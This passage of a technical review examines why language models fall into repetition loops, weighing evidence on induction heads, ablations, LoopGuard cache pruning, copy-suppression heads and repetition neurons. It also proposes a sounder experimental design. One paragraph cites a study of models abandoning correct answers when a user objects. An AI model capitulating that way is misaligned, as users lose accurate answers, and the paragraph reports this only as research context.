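Natural and induced loops were nearly indistinguishable in Pythia-70m, the smallest model, which relied on the same two heads in both conditions. The activity of these heads jumped at the second cycle. The model also tended to fall into much shorter cycles. In Pythia-6.9b, the pattern resembled the one in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with hints of diffuse support in natural loops and several heads working against the cycle in induced ones. But Mahaut and Franzon warn against relying too much on this result, because they ran the model at reduced numerical precision and followed its heads for only six cycles.

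Mahaut and Franzon follow repetition through training in a revised version of their paper. Induced loops come to depend on a dedicated network of attention heads, which specialise gradually. They found no defined circuit behind natural loops, which appear early in training. Attention in natural loops also falls disproportionately on tokens that carry little information, which they interpret as a fallback for when the model can't retrieve relevant context.

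The gradual specialisation is good evidence that induced loops use a learned copying mechanism. The early appearance of natural loops is weaker evidence that they don't rely on copying, since later natural loops may have a different mechanism.

Attention to low-information tokens is more informative, but it has to be compared with the next token in the loop. At the end of the Mortal Kombat line, an induction head should attend to the earlier blank line, because the blank line comes next. If the head still attends to the blank line when the next word is "Kombat", it isn't doing prefix matching. There may be no relevant token for it to attend to, and many heads then attend to a token that contributes little to the output.

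### Heads locked on the end of the text

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, give attention a larger role. They propose that loops persist because a subset of heads locks onto a narrow span near the end of the text. Their argument starts from rotary position embeddings, a common method of encoding word order. The method rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. When a head compares the two, only the distance between them affects the result. The score that a head gives position i when the model is at position t is

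s(t, i) = Σ q_t^(j) · R(ω_j(t − i)) k_i^(j), summed over j = 1, 2, 3, …

Here q_t and k_i are the query and key before rotation. The method splits them into two-dimensional blocks, indexed by j. R is a rotation, and ω_j is the fixed rotation speed of block j.

Now suppose the model is in a loop with n tokens per cycle, and that the queries and keys have become nearly the same from one cycle to the next. Then q_t ≈ q_(t−n) and k_i ≈ k_(i−n). The distance between t − n and i − n is also the same as that between t and i, so

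s(t, i) ≈ s(t − n, i − n).

With a 25-token cycle, a head that gave position 476 a high score from position 500 will give position 501 a high score from position 525. The scores repeat approximately in every cycle, and the error grows with the differences between the queries and keys of successive cycles.

Measurements from another model support the starting assumption. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied loops in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to write out its reasoning. They compared its activation vectors at identical tokens, such as a sentence-opening "But", in successive cycles. After many cycles, the vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1, and the distance between them was nearly zero.

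The argument plausibly explains why an established loop is stable, but not how it starts, because it assumes that the activity already repeats. It also isn't specific to induction heads. In the example, position 476 is 24 places back, where an induction head would attend, but the equation holds equally for a previous-token head or a head that attends to the last few words. Xu, Wu and colleagues also describe the output of the locked heads as nearly constant from step to step, but their equation supports only the weaker claim that the output repeats once per cycle. A loop needs output that varies within the cycle, since constant output would not explain how a 25-token cycle moves from one word to the next.

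They also sketch an argument that small disturbances die out, so the model returns to the loop after a slight deviation. The argument assumes that the model's own update shrinks such disturbances, but they do not measure this.

Their attention maps raise another difficulty for the copying explanation. During a loop, the maps for selected heads in layers 16 and 20 to 22 show narrow vertical stripes, whereas prefix matching should produce diagonals. A vertical stripe means that the head attends to the same position from many successive positions, whichever word comes next. Several parallel stripes could mean that it attends to the same bracket or comma in every copy. These heads were selected examples, and others may well have shown diagonals, but the stripes are poor evidence of induction.

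Duan and colleagues found that attention in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was highest on the first tokens of the context and on the last 128, a pattern they call V-shaped. Many models also distribute attention this way in normal text. Duan and colleagues argue that the pattern becomes harmful once repeated text fills the recent part of the context, because the model then conditions mostly on its own repetitions. In their recordings, attention to repeated tokens rose as the loop went on.

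Some of that rise would occur even if heads didn't attend more strongly to repeated text. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all previous tokens, then after 1,000 tokens of ordinary text and 250 repeated tokens, the repeated part receives 20% of the attention. When the repeated part reaches 1,000 tokens, it receives 50%. A rising total is therefore informative only when compared with the share that uniform attention would give. Even a total above that share wouldn't show whether the head was matching tokens or favouring recent ones.

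Duan and colleagues' observations of how these loops began are valuable because the loops occurred naturally. They compared 50 looping and 50 non-looping outputs and tracked words such as "But" and "Wait", which often open a sentence in which the model reconsiders its answer. Just before exact repetition began, these words became unusually frequent, and later instances attended more to earlier instances of the same word. This is same-token attention, not prefix matching. The increase in the number of such words would also raise the total attention between them.

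Duan and colleagues also sorted the sentences of each output into 200 groups by the model's internal activity. The model began cycling through the same few groups well before it repeated any sentence exactly. A head that copies word for word can't account for this early phase. Heads that match tokens of similar meaning might contribute. The model might also keep trying the same idea in different words because it can't solve a reasoning problem.

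### Removing the repeated text

Xu, Wu and colleagues intervened by deleting the repeated text from the model's *key-value cache*, which stores the keys and values of earlier positions so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. They argue that reusing the cache stabilises loops, but reusing a full cache can't have this effect. Later text never changes earlier keys and values in these models, so recomputing them would give the same output apart from rounding. Deleting part of the cache can change the output because attention heads can no longer retrieve anything from the deleted positions.

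Their method, LoopGuard, monitors the latest 256 tokens for signs of looping. It checks whether the text contains few distinct tokens, whether it compresses unusually well, and whether the top token has had a probability above 0.9 for at least six steps. If at least two of these signs are present and other checks confirm that the repetition persists, LoopGuard prunes the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the distant context and some recent tokens, and drops the repeated blocks.

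They tested it with two sets of prompts designed to cause loops. In the first, the model had to list the people, places and organisations in a long news transcript in a strict format. With a full cache, one output repeated the entry "U.S. Air Force Academy" without end. In the second, the model had to interpret a long story, correct itself, expand and repeat, and the prompt already included one or two rounds of this. These prompts are closer to induced or requested repetition than to natural loops. The table gives the share of outputs that looped under greedy decoding.

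| Cache policy | Qwen3-1.7B, lists | Llama-3.2-1B, lists | Qwen3-1.7B, stories | Llama-3.2-1B, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Keep the first tokens and a recent window (StreamingLLM) | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Keep the tokens that have received most attention (H2O) | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Remove the repeated text when a loop begins (LoopGuard) | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

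LoopGuard lowered the loop rate by more than 90 percentage points in every case. An output counted as a loop only if it also ran almost to the limit of 2,500 tokens, and outputs with LoopGuard averaged roughly 1,300 to 1,500. General damage to the model's performance doesn't seem to be the reason, since on a separate test of questions requiring several pieces of evidence, the score with LoopGuard was 53.6, slightly above the 50.5 with a full cache.

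The two other pruning methods serve as a partial control. Both discard much of the context but tend to keep the repeated text, one because it is recent and the other because it attracts attention. Neither reduced looping, so having less context is not enough to stop a loop. Timing also matters, because a version of LoopGuard that pruned continuously still looped in 79.8% of cases. A comparison that deletes an equal amount of non-repeated text at the same moments is still missing.

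The result rules out the explanation that these loops depended only on the current token, like the loop in the four-word toy model. Such a loop would continue after LoopGuard prunes the cache, because the last token written is still the model's next input. These loops evidently also needed the earlier copies.

LoopGuard's results provide little evidence about which components use the repeated text, because the method deletes that text for every head in every layer. Induction heads lose the matches they would copy from, but heads that attend to recent text lose that text as well, and neurons that respond to repetition lose the information that attention heads bring them about earlier tokens. The deletion should therefore reduce loops whichever of these mechanisms causes them. A test of copying by induction heads would have to block only the connections from those heads to the tokens they match,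 and leave the same tokens available to every other head.

### When attention and probability move apart

More attention to a repeated word doesn't always make the word more likely. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability both directly after the repeated block and at the end of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

When Wang measured the noun's probability directly after the block in three models, it rose with each added copy and levelled off at around 20 copies. At the end of the new sentence, the probability usually rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after 30. The average probability peaked before 30 copies in ten of the 11 models that generate text from left to right, and was still rising at 30 in the other, SmolLM2-1.7B.

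Wang's main statistic makes the result look more uniform than this. It averages the fall from each noun's highest probability to its probability at 30 copies, and this average is positive in all 13 models tested, including two that fill in missing words. But the range used to find the highest probability includes 30 copies, so the fall can never be negative, and random variation alone would make the average positive. The average curves are better evidence, and most of them turn downwards.

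Meanwhile, attention from the end of the new sentence to the repeated block increased. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from about 11% of the total with three copies to about 47% with 30, although attention per copy fell by more than half. Yet the average probability across all the nouns tested in that model fell from 0.125 at five copies to 0.062 at 30. Wang measured attention for only ten nouns and describes the result as a correlation, but it still shows that total attention to repeated text does not reliably predict its effect.

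The standard induction circuit largely explains why extra copies help reliably in only one of the two places. Directly after the block, the current token is the noun, and the same noun followed each of its earlier occurrences, so an induction head has many matches to copy from. After "The word I keep thinking about is", the current token is "is", which hasn't occurred before, so a head that matches on the current token has nothing to copy, however much other heads attend to the block. A loop keeps the model in the first situation, because each new token continues a sequence that already has a match. The circuit doesn't explain why the probability falls at high counts.

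Even clear prefix matching wouldn't establish that a head causes a loop, because repeated text produces that attention pattern whether or not the model goes on repeating. When a song's refrain appears a second time, an induction head will match its words to the first appearance, but the model may still continue with the next verse. The value a head retrieves may also have almost no effect on the prediction of the loop token, or later layers may cancel the effect.

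Measuring each head's contribution to the logits, as Mahaut and Franzon did, removes part of this uncertainty because it shows whether the head's own output favours the loop token. But this measurement leaves out effects that pass through other components. For example, a previous-token head could have a contrast of zero even if removing it would stop the loop.

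## Disabling or weakening induction heads in trained models

Disabling the induction heads and seeing whether the loop stops is a more direct test than measuring what heads add to the logits. The test works only if disabling the heads removes the model's ability to copy, but it removes only part of that ability.

### What models lose without these heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled induction heads in Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages over ordinary text. As a control, they did this to random heads in the same layers.

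In a task called Repetition, the model saw ten labelled letter sequences and had to label another. Alternating sequences such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo", and random ones such as "Z E W F" had the label "Bar". Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Disable the top 1% of heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Disable a random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
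| Disable the top 3% of heads | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Disable a random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Block only the induction attention of the top 1% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Block only the induction attention of the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

Disabling the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B, about ten heads, lowered performance by 31.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for random heads. With 3% disabled, the model performed close to chance.

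For the last two rows, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads running but stopped them from attending to the labels, line breaks and colons that had followed earlier matches. Llama-3-8B lost almost as much accuracy as when they disabled the heads completely, and InternLM2-20B lost more when they blocked 3% of heads this way than when they disabled them. This is good evidence that the heads matter because of their prefix matching. Blocking may have done more harm in InternLM2-20B because a blocked head still has to attend to something and could pass on misleading information, whereas a disabled head passes on only an average.

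*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* repeated the task with Llama-3.1-8B and reported accuracy separately for the two classes. Disabling 1% of heads hardly changed accuracy on alternating sequences but lowered it by 44 points on random ones. Disabling 3% lowered it by 77 points on alternating sequences and raised it by 15 on random ones. Since the classes are equally large, overall accuracy fell by about 23 points and then 31, close to Crosbie and Shutova's results. The model seems to have favoured one answer with 1% of heads disabled and the other with 3% disabled. A count of repetitive outputs could also change direction as more heads are disabled, even if the model's ability to use its context declines steadily.

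In the Repetition task, the model recognizes a pattern and answers with one label, so it doesn't have to repeat anything. The results show that induction heads are important for using patterns in the context, but a model that has lost this ability might still loop. Crosbie and Shutova also note that ablation can't show whether other mechanisms contribute to the same ability.

### Copying words and copying meanings

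Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models can copy through *concept induction heads* as well as the usual induction heads, which they call *token induction heads*. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a word that spans several tokens and transfer the meaning of the whole word.

They identified both kinds by patching a head's output from a run on repeated text into a run without the repetition. A token induction head raises the probability of the next token in a random sequence. A concept induction head raises the probability of a later token in a familiar word or name. For example, if "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", the head makes "ax" more likely at the position where the next token is "w". Few heads ranked near the top on both measures, especially in the two Llama models.

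Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with their averages and gave the models lists to copy or translate. Without its token induction heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still copy English words and translate from other languages. It could still copy without its concept induction heads, but it lost much of its ability to translate.

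Models began to paraphrase when Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 of their token induction heads. The researchers gave Llama-2-7b a literary sentence twice, which would normally lead it to write the sentence a third time. The altered model instead changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", dropped a phrase and rearranged the rest. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short program as an equivalent one-line expression. They chose 32 because models with that many heads disabled paraphrase but still copy to some extent.

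This suggests two predictions about loops. First, if token induction heads keep a loop going, disabling them should often make the model paraphrase itself repeatedly instead of returning to useful text. The output would no longer meet the strict definition of a loop, but a reader would still call it stuck. Second, a loop of serial numbers or arbitrary code should break more easily than a loop of ordinary words, which concept induction heads could sustain.

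One of their examples shows an exact loop after the ablation. They gave Pythia-6.9b a numbered vocabulary list twice and disabled 32 token induction heads. The model stopped copying the list and wrote "English-French dictionary" on line after line. That phrase wasn't in the prompt, so the model started and continued a new loop without its strongest heads for literal copying.

This example is a single sampled output from Pythia-6.9b, the model in which the two kinds of copying were hardest to separate. Disabling its token induction heads also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms may be partly fused in this model, which was trained on far less data than the others. A concept induction head could also have copied a phrase as familiar as "English-French dictionary". The example is therefore evidence against the claim that every loop needs the top token induction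 heads, but not against the broader claim that loops are copying.

### Weakening the heads during requested repetition

Wang and colleagues tested the copying explanation by weakening induction heads while a model generated text. They asked five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. For requests above eight, they wrote the first eight tokens of the answer themselves. The models often continued far beyond the requested number, sometimes until they reached the length limit. They were more likely to do this with common words and numbers, and often stopped early with rare tokens.

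They argue that the problem isn't poor counting, because the models usually wrote too many copies. But poor counting could also produce errors in one direction, since a model without a reliable count may keep giving the repeated token a higher probability than the token that ends the answer.

To find the induction heads, they used a string of random tokens in which B follows A once and A appears again at the end, so that copying predicts B. A corrupted version has another token in place of B. They patched each head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much of B's logit returned:

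I = (patched logit − corrupted logit) / (clean logit − corrupted logit)

If B's logit is 10 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 4 after patching, the head's importance is 0.25. They counted the 2% of heads with the highest importance as induction heads. Their *toxicity ratio* at each step of generation is the sum of absolute importance, |I|, over these heads divided by the same sum over all heads. They call the model's state toxic when the ratio reaches 0.65. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio rose sharply when the model was repeating on request and stayed fairly low on ordinary test questions.

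A high ratio is weak evidence that induction heads cause the repetition, since text full of copies gives these heads more to match whether or not they cause it. Because the ratio uses absolute values, a head that lowers the logit of the copied token counts as much as one that raises it. It's also unclear what the corrupted run should be once the text contains hundreds of copies. Changing one of 300 copies would barely affect the prediction, so the denominator of I would be close to zero.

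Wang and colleagues support the theory with two lemmas. According to one, the expected toxicity ratio never falls once it has passed the threshold. The proof is informal and amounts to the idea that copying makes more copying likely. The other gives a lower bound on how fast entropy falls, where H is the entropy at each step, τ the toxicity ratio, V the vocabulary size and k a positive constant:

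E[H(t) − H(t+1)] ≥ k · τ(t) · log V

This bound can't hold as stated. For a single repeated token, the proof gives k = 1. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so at a ratio of 0.65 the entropy would have to fall by at least 7.8 nats at every step. But the reported entropy is only 4.8 at the start of the toxic condition, and entropy can't go below zero. The error comes from assuming that the model gave every token equal probability at the previous step. The measured fall in entropy may still be real, but the lemma doesn't explain it.

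Wang and colleagues weakened the induction heads gradually as the answer grew, dividing each head's output at step t by log(t + 2). They compared this with dividing by t and with halving the output throughout. The table shows the fraction of each head's output that remains, along with their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when they asked for 512 copies. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Without scaling, it was 2.21.

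| | Divide by log(t + 2) | Divide by t | Halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output left at step 10 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Output left at step 100 | 22% | 1% | 50% |
| Output left at step 500 | 16% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Copies written | 118.9 | 186.7 | Ran past the limit |
| Perplexity | 2.25 | 2.27 | 2.31 |

The figure of 118.9 copies conflicts with the paper's text, which reports that logarithmic scaling made the model follow the requested number accurately up to 512. If 118.9 is right, the model stopped after less than a quarter of the requested copies. Weakening the heads would then have made the model stop too early instead of too late, which would still suggest the heads help sustain the repetition.

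But weakening the heads more didn't always reduce copying more. Dividing by t almost removes the heads after 100 tokens, yet the model wrote more copies than with the milder logarithmic scaling. Wang and colleagues also report that adding 1 to t controlled repetition too weakly and adding 10 restricted the heads too much, but after 100 tokens these settings differ by less than 2%. Either the first few tokens have a very large influence or the differences aren't robust.

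The experiment also lacks a control that weakens the same number of other heads, so the shorter answers could come from general damage to a model that needs many heads to continue a long, monotonous task. Because the instruction asked for repetition, copying was the correct behaviour for the first 512 tokens. The experiment therefore tests whether the model stops repeating, and provides little evidence about how a model falls into a loop that nobody requested.

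arXiv lists the paper as withdrawn in December 2025. Together, the withdrawal and the conflicting numbers are reason to give the experiment little weight until someone repeats it, though the withdrawal doesn't show which results are wrong, if any.

### Disabling the heads in natural loops

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* includes an ablation during natural repetition. The models sampled ten tokens, then continued with greedy decoding, up to 200 tokens. A text counted as repetitive if the same ten tokens occurred three times at regular intervals within a span of 100 tokens. The researchers disabled heads in 100 repetitive texts from the point where the repetition began. They used Llama-3.1-8B for the main experiment and also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B.

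In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the 31 heads (3%) with the highest prefix-matching scores sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts. Disabling random heads also reduced it, but less. Disabling more induction heads than the top 31 made repetition increase again.

This is better evidence for the copying view than requested repetition, because the loops arose on their own and the experiment had a control. The researchers infer from the effect of random heads that many heads contribute to repetition, but they also infer from the sharp drop at 3% that only a small group is truly responsible. Both could be partly right if a few heads contribute a lot and many others a little.

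Another possible explanation for the effect of random heads is that all 100 texts were repetitive to begin with, so any intervention could only lower the number. Suppose a model loops on 30% of prompts, and an intervention only gives it a fresh chance to loop or not. Among texts selected because they looped, the rate would fall from 100% to 30%, even though the model is as prone to looping as before. This effect is probably smaller here, since the model keeps the text it has already written. Still, only the difference between ablating induction heads and ablating random heads is evidence about induction heads. Applying the same ablation to texts that didn't loop would show whether it also creates new loops.

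General damage to the model could explain part of that difference. In the classification tests, disabling several induction heads sometimes made Llama-3.1-8B produce broken output. Broken text might avoid exact repetition without being any better, and the researchers didn't report text quality after disabling the heads. Their description of the score used to select heads is also ambiguous. One sentence describes attention to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, as in prefix matching, but another describes attention to the earlier copy itself, which would select same-token heads.

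The return of repetition after larger ablations is hard to explain if copying is the only cause of loops. It makes more sense if a badly damaged model loops because it mostly produces common words and phrases, as the four-word toy model does. Removing a few heads would then stop some loops that depend on copying, while removing many would create loops that don't.

### An ablation that increased repetition in GPT-2

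An independent researcher's experiment on GPT-2 small produced the opposite result to the 3% ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the top six of the model's 144 heads by induction score raised a measure of local repetition by 0.3065, while disabling other heads at random changed it by −0.0170. The increase was largest with three to five heads disabled, peaking at four, and shrank when more were disabled. Disabling single heads usually had little effect. The larger GPT-2 medium showed a similar but weaker increase.

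The project began with the prompt "The capital of India is". The intact model's most probable next word was "home". After the ablation of its main copying heads, the most probable word was "India", so the model repeated a word from the prompt even without those heads.

The result is less relevant to loops than it seems, because the measure counts repeated tokens within a short window, such as 20 tokens. A sentence that uses "the" three times scores higher than one that uses it once, although neither is a loop. A loop of 25 different tokens scores zero with a 20-token window, because no window contains the same token twice. The loops that Mahaut and Franzon recorded in Pythia-1.4b averaged about 25 tokens. An ablation could therefore raise the score while the number of loops stays the same or falls.

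The researcher also restored the original activity of the disabled heads, which reversed 96.5% of the increase. This confirms that disabling the heads caused the increase, but it doesn't show that induction heads normally prevent repetition, because restoring what an ablation removed should largely undo its effect whatever the heads do.

One plausible explanation is that GPT-2 needs induction heads to use much of the information in its context, and that without them it relies more on words that are common or have recently appeared, which tend to recur. The average entropy of its predictions rose slightly after the ablation, so the model hadn't become more certain. The explanation could still hold, because a repeated word can be the most probable choice even when its probability is low.

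If this reading is correct, GPT-2 can repeat itself without its main induction heads, but this doesn't show what sustains a loop in the intact model.

### Heads that suppress copying and heads that compensate

Some heads suppress copying, and an ablation can remove them by mistake. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the context, this head lowers the token's logit. They attributed 76.9% of the head's effect to this mechanism, and found that the head improves the model's calibration by countering naive copying.

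A copy-suppression head can look like an induction head. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", earlier layers predict "sat", and a copy-suppression head attends to the earlier "sat" and suppresses that prediction. An induction head attends to the same word, so both can have high prefix-matching scores. Disabling a set of supposed induction heads that includes a suppressor therefore removes part of the model's protection against repetition, which could account for some of the increase in repetition in GPT-2. Checking the copying score of each of the six heads would show whether it does.

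Suppression also hides part of the effect of disabling an induction head that really is copying. Suppose the induction head adds 3 to the logit of the loop token and a suppressor subtracts 1, for a net effect of 2. Without the induction head, the suppressor has less to suppress. If its effect falls to zero, the logit drops by only 2, not 3. When later parts of a network compensate for a disabled component, this is called *self-repair*. McDougall and colleagues found that reduced suppression explained 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task.

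Other components can take over the function of a disabled one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that, in experiments on factual recall, disabling one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found *backup heads* that behave similarly. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation, called self-repair, for individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The model compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but only partly, so disabling them still caused a small, noticeable change in the logits.

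Self-repair makes negative results hard to interpret. If a loop continues after induction heads are ablated, those heads may not have been sustaining it, or backup heads may have taken over. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure the remaining heads' contributions to the loop token before and after the ablation, since the contributions of backup heads would increase if they had taken over. Self-repair may also be why disabling single heads in GPT-2 had so little effect.

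### Errors in the intervention itself

An ablation can also fail because the code disables the wrong thing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined an existing program meant to disable single heads in GPT-2 small. The program used a *hook*, a piece of code that changes a model's activity at a chosen point. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads and then mixes them with a matrix. The hook acted after the mixing, so it removed a slice of all the heads' combined output instead of one head's output.

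Huang compared this hook with a correct one on a copying task in which the model had to complete the second copy of a four-word sequence. The measured effects of the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057 between the two methods, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. A study with this error could report a precise result for "induction heads" without having disabled any of them.

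Accuracy was also a poor measure of the effects of ablation. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the copying sequences correctly, and none of the addition problems that Huang used for comparison. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it couldn't show whether an ablation made addition worse. On the copying task, accuracy would stay the same if the model became much less confident in the right word but still ranked it first. The probability of the correct answer was a more sensitive measure. Disabling one of the five most important heads reduced the logarithm of this probability by an average of 0.412, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 0.66. The average reduction was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. Huang had chosen the heads on half of the examples and measured these effects on the other half.

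Three of these five heads were in the first layer, and a fourth was in the second. A head in the first layer can't be a standard induction head, which needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Such heads may do early processing that many tasks need. Consistent with this, Huang found no robust evidence that the five heads mattered more for copying than for addition. A large effect on copying is therefore not enough to identify an induction head. The same concern applies to any study that selects heads by their effect on a copying task, including that of Wang and colleagues, although they used patching rather than ablation.

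How often a model loops can depend on the program that runs it, even when the code is correct. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied why models abandon correct answers when a user objects. They generated text with two programs, a fast one and one that allows hooks. With greedy decoding and identical weights, Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetition loops in 13% of conversations in the program that allows hooks, but in fewer than 1% in the fast one. They report no such problem with Qwen2.5-7B.

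The loops occurred in 94 conversations with the ablation and 94 without it, so the ablation didn't cause them and they didn't bias the comparison. But if a researcher generated the normal outputs with the fast program and the ablated outputs with the other program, the ablation would appear to raise looping by about 12 percentage points even if it had no effect.

Numerical precision may also matter. When Aamir and Bin Adil switched to less precise arithmetic, between 10% and 12% of their conversations changed classification. Under greedy decoding, a small rounding difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen, and all later text can then differ. A fair comparison has to run both conditions with the same program and precision.

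### Designing a sound test

A better experiment would start with a large set of ordinary prompts, both those that lead to loops and those that don't. An ablation that ends 40 loops but starts 40 on other prompts changes which prompts cause loops without making the model less likely to loop. The experiment should also include models trained to write long chains of reasoning, since looping is a practical problem in these models and the ablations described above did not include any.

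Researchers should select induction heads using separate text and require both prefix matching and a positive copying score, which excludes heads that suppress copying. They should also examine concept induction heads separately, because a loop that continues through copied meanings could otherwise look like a loop without copying.

The most precise intervention would follow Crosbie and Shutova and block only the attention that prefix matching uses. In the fifth pass of a 25-token cycle, the next token has already appeared 24, 49, 74 and 99 positions before the current one. The intervention would stop the induction heads from attending to any of these positions, because each could supply the next token. Every other head could still attend to them, unlike with LoopGuard's cache pruning.

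Blocking these connections before the second copy begins would test whether induction heads help to start the loop, and blocking them after several copies would test whether they keep it going. As a control, researchers would apply an equivalent block to many sets of other heads in the same layers, choosing sets for which the block is equally damaging to the model.

Researchers should report both the logits and complete new outputs. Along a recorded loop, they can measure the difference between the logit of the loop token and that of its strongest competitor. This can reveal an effect too small to change the output, and it can show whether the loop is most likely to break when it returns to the start of the cycle. New outputs are necessary because a loop may resume a few words after it breaks. Researchers should check them separately for exact cycles, paraphrases and incoherent text.

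The experiment also needs enough loops to distinguish an effect from chance. Suppose 70% of loops continue after the control and 60% continue after the researchers block the induction heads. With 100 loops in each group, this difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. With 400 in each group, it is about three times the standard error.

Researchers could also run the test in reverse. They could take a text that repeats a sentence once and then moves on, and insert the outputs that the induction heads produce during an established loop of that sentence. If this makes the model loop, but inserting the outputs of control heads does not, the induction heads can help cause a loop as well as maintain one.

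| Result of blocking the induction heads' matches | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Loops end much more often than with the control, and the text remains coherent | Copying by these heads sustains natural loops |
| Exact cycles end, but the model keeps paraphrasing the same sentence | These heads supply the exact wording, and something else keeps the model on the same idea |
| Loops continue, and other heads add more to the loop token than before | Backup heads have taken over, so the test has to include them |
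| Loops continue, and other heads add no more than before | Other components were already enough to sustain the loops |
| Loops end about as often as with the control | The loops are sensitive to disturbance in general, which doesn't implicate induction heads |

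## Neurons and features that drive repetition, and their relation to induction heads

If a loop continues after its induction heads are removed, something else must be raising the logits of the repeated tokens. The main candidates are feed-forward neurons that become more active during repetition and features (directions in the model's activations) that make the model repeat itself when strengthened.

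Neither property shows where such a component gets its information. A feed-forward neuron reads only the vector at its own position, so it can't compare the current text with earlier text unless attention heads have brought information about the earlier text to that position. If induction heads brought it, the neuron is a *relay* that passes on, and perhaps amplifies, what those heads detected. If other heads brought it, or if the neuron activates for reasons unrelated to matching text, it is an *independent source* of repetition.

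### Finding repetition neurons

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model, LLM-jp-3-1.8B. Each model sampled ten tokens and then continued with greedy decoding, so the loops arose naturally. They placed the onset of each loop at the start of the second copy of the repeated text. They scored each neuron by its average activity over the 30 tokens starting at the onset, minus its average over the 30 tokens before.

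Only a small number of neurons had high scores. In each model, the last layer contained the most neurons from the top 0.5%, with a second peak in the middle layers. In Gemma-2B, the four highest-scoring neurons became steadily more active as the loop went on. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons make the model copy.

This score is better at finding neurons that respond to a loop than neurons that start one. A neuron that became active 30 tokens before the onset and stayed equally active would score zero, even though it became active early enough to be a cause. The score also picks up neurons that respond to anything else that changes at the onset, such as the model's growing certainty about the next token.

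### Switching the neurons off and on

Hiraoka and Inui then took 100 new looping texts per model and zeroed the neurons' activity from the onset of the loop. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, and by up to 35% in Gemma-2B when they scored neurons over 10 or 15 tokens instead of 30. Zeroing random neurons had less effect. The English models became only moderately worse at predicting ordinary text, so general damage is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

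In one example, Gemma-2B was listing parts of a home as questions and then kept repeating "The driveway?". With 600 repetition neurons switched off, it stopped listing and wrote normal sentences. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that some of these neurons help the model copy the template "The ...?" and others help it copy the word "driveway".

They attribute roughly 30% of the repetition problem to these neurons and ask what causes the other 70%. But the effects of ablating different components need not add up to 100%. If induction heads and repetition neurons formed a chain and every loop needed both, switching off either would stop every loop, and each would appear to cause 100% of them. If other components compensated for the switched-off neurons, the neurons' contribution would look too small. The 30% is the proportion of loops that stopped when the neurons were switched off, and it may not hold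 for larger models, since the effect was weaker in Gemma-7B.

For the opposite test, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 texts that didn't loop and added 1 to the repetition neurons' activity from the 51st token on. The more neurons they strengthened, the more texts looped. Strengthening random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, and they suggest that unstable internal states may contribute. Perplexity on ordinary text rose above 100 when they strengthened 500 repetition neurons in Gemma-2B or 800 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, while GPT-2, a much older model, scores about 18 on the same text. A model this disrupted might loop simply because it no longer works properly.

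The text the model repeated is more informative than how often it looped. In another example, Hiraoka and Inui strengthened the neurons while Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sink drains. The model finished its sentence and then began repeating sentences, including one it had written before the intervention.

The intervention strengthened each neuron by the same amount at every step, so the added activity can't have favoured "stainless" at one step, "steel" at the next and "sink" at the one after. Attention heads must have retrieved the words in order, so the strengthened neurons probably made the model rely more on heads that copy. Neurons could start a loop in this way, but the loop would still involve copying.

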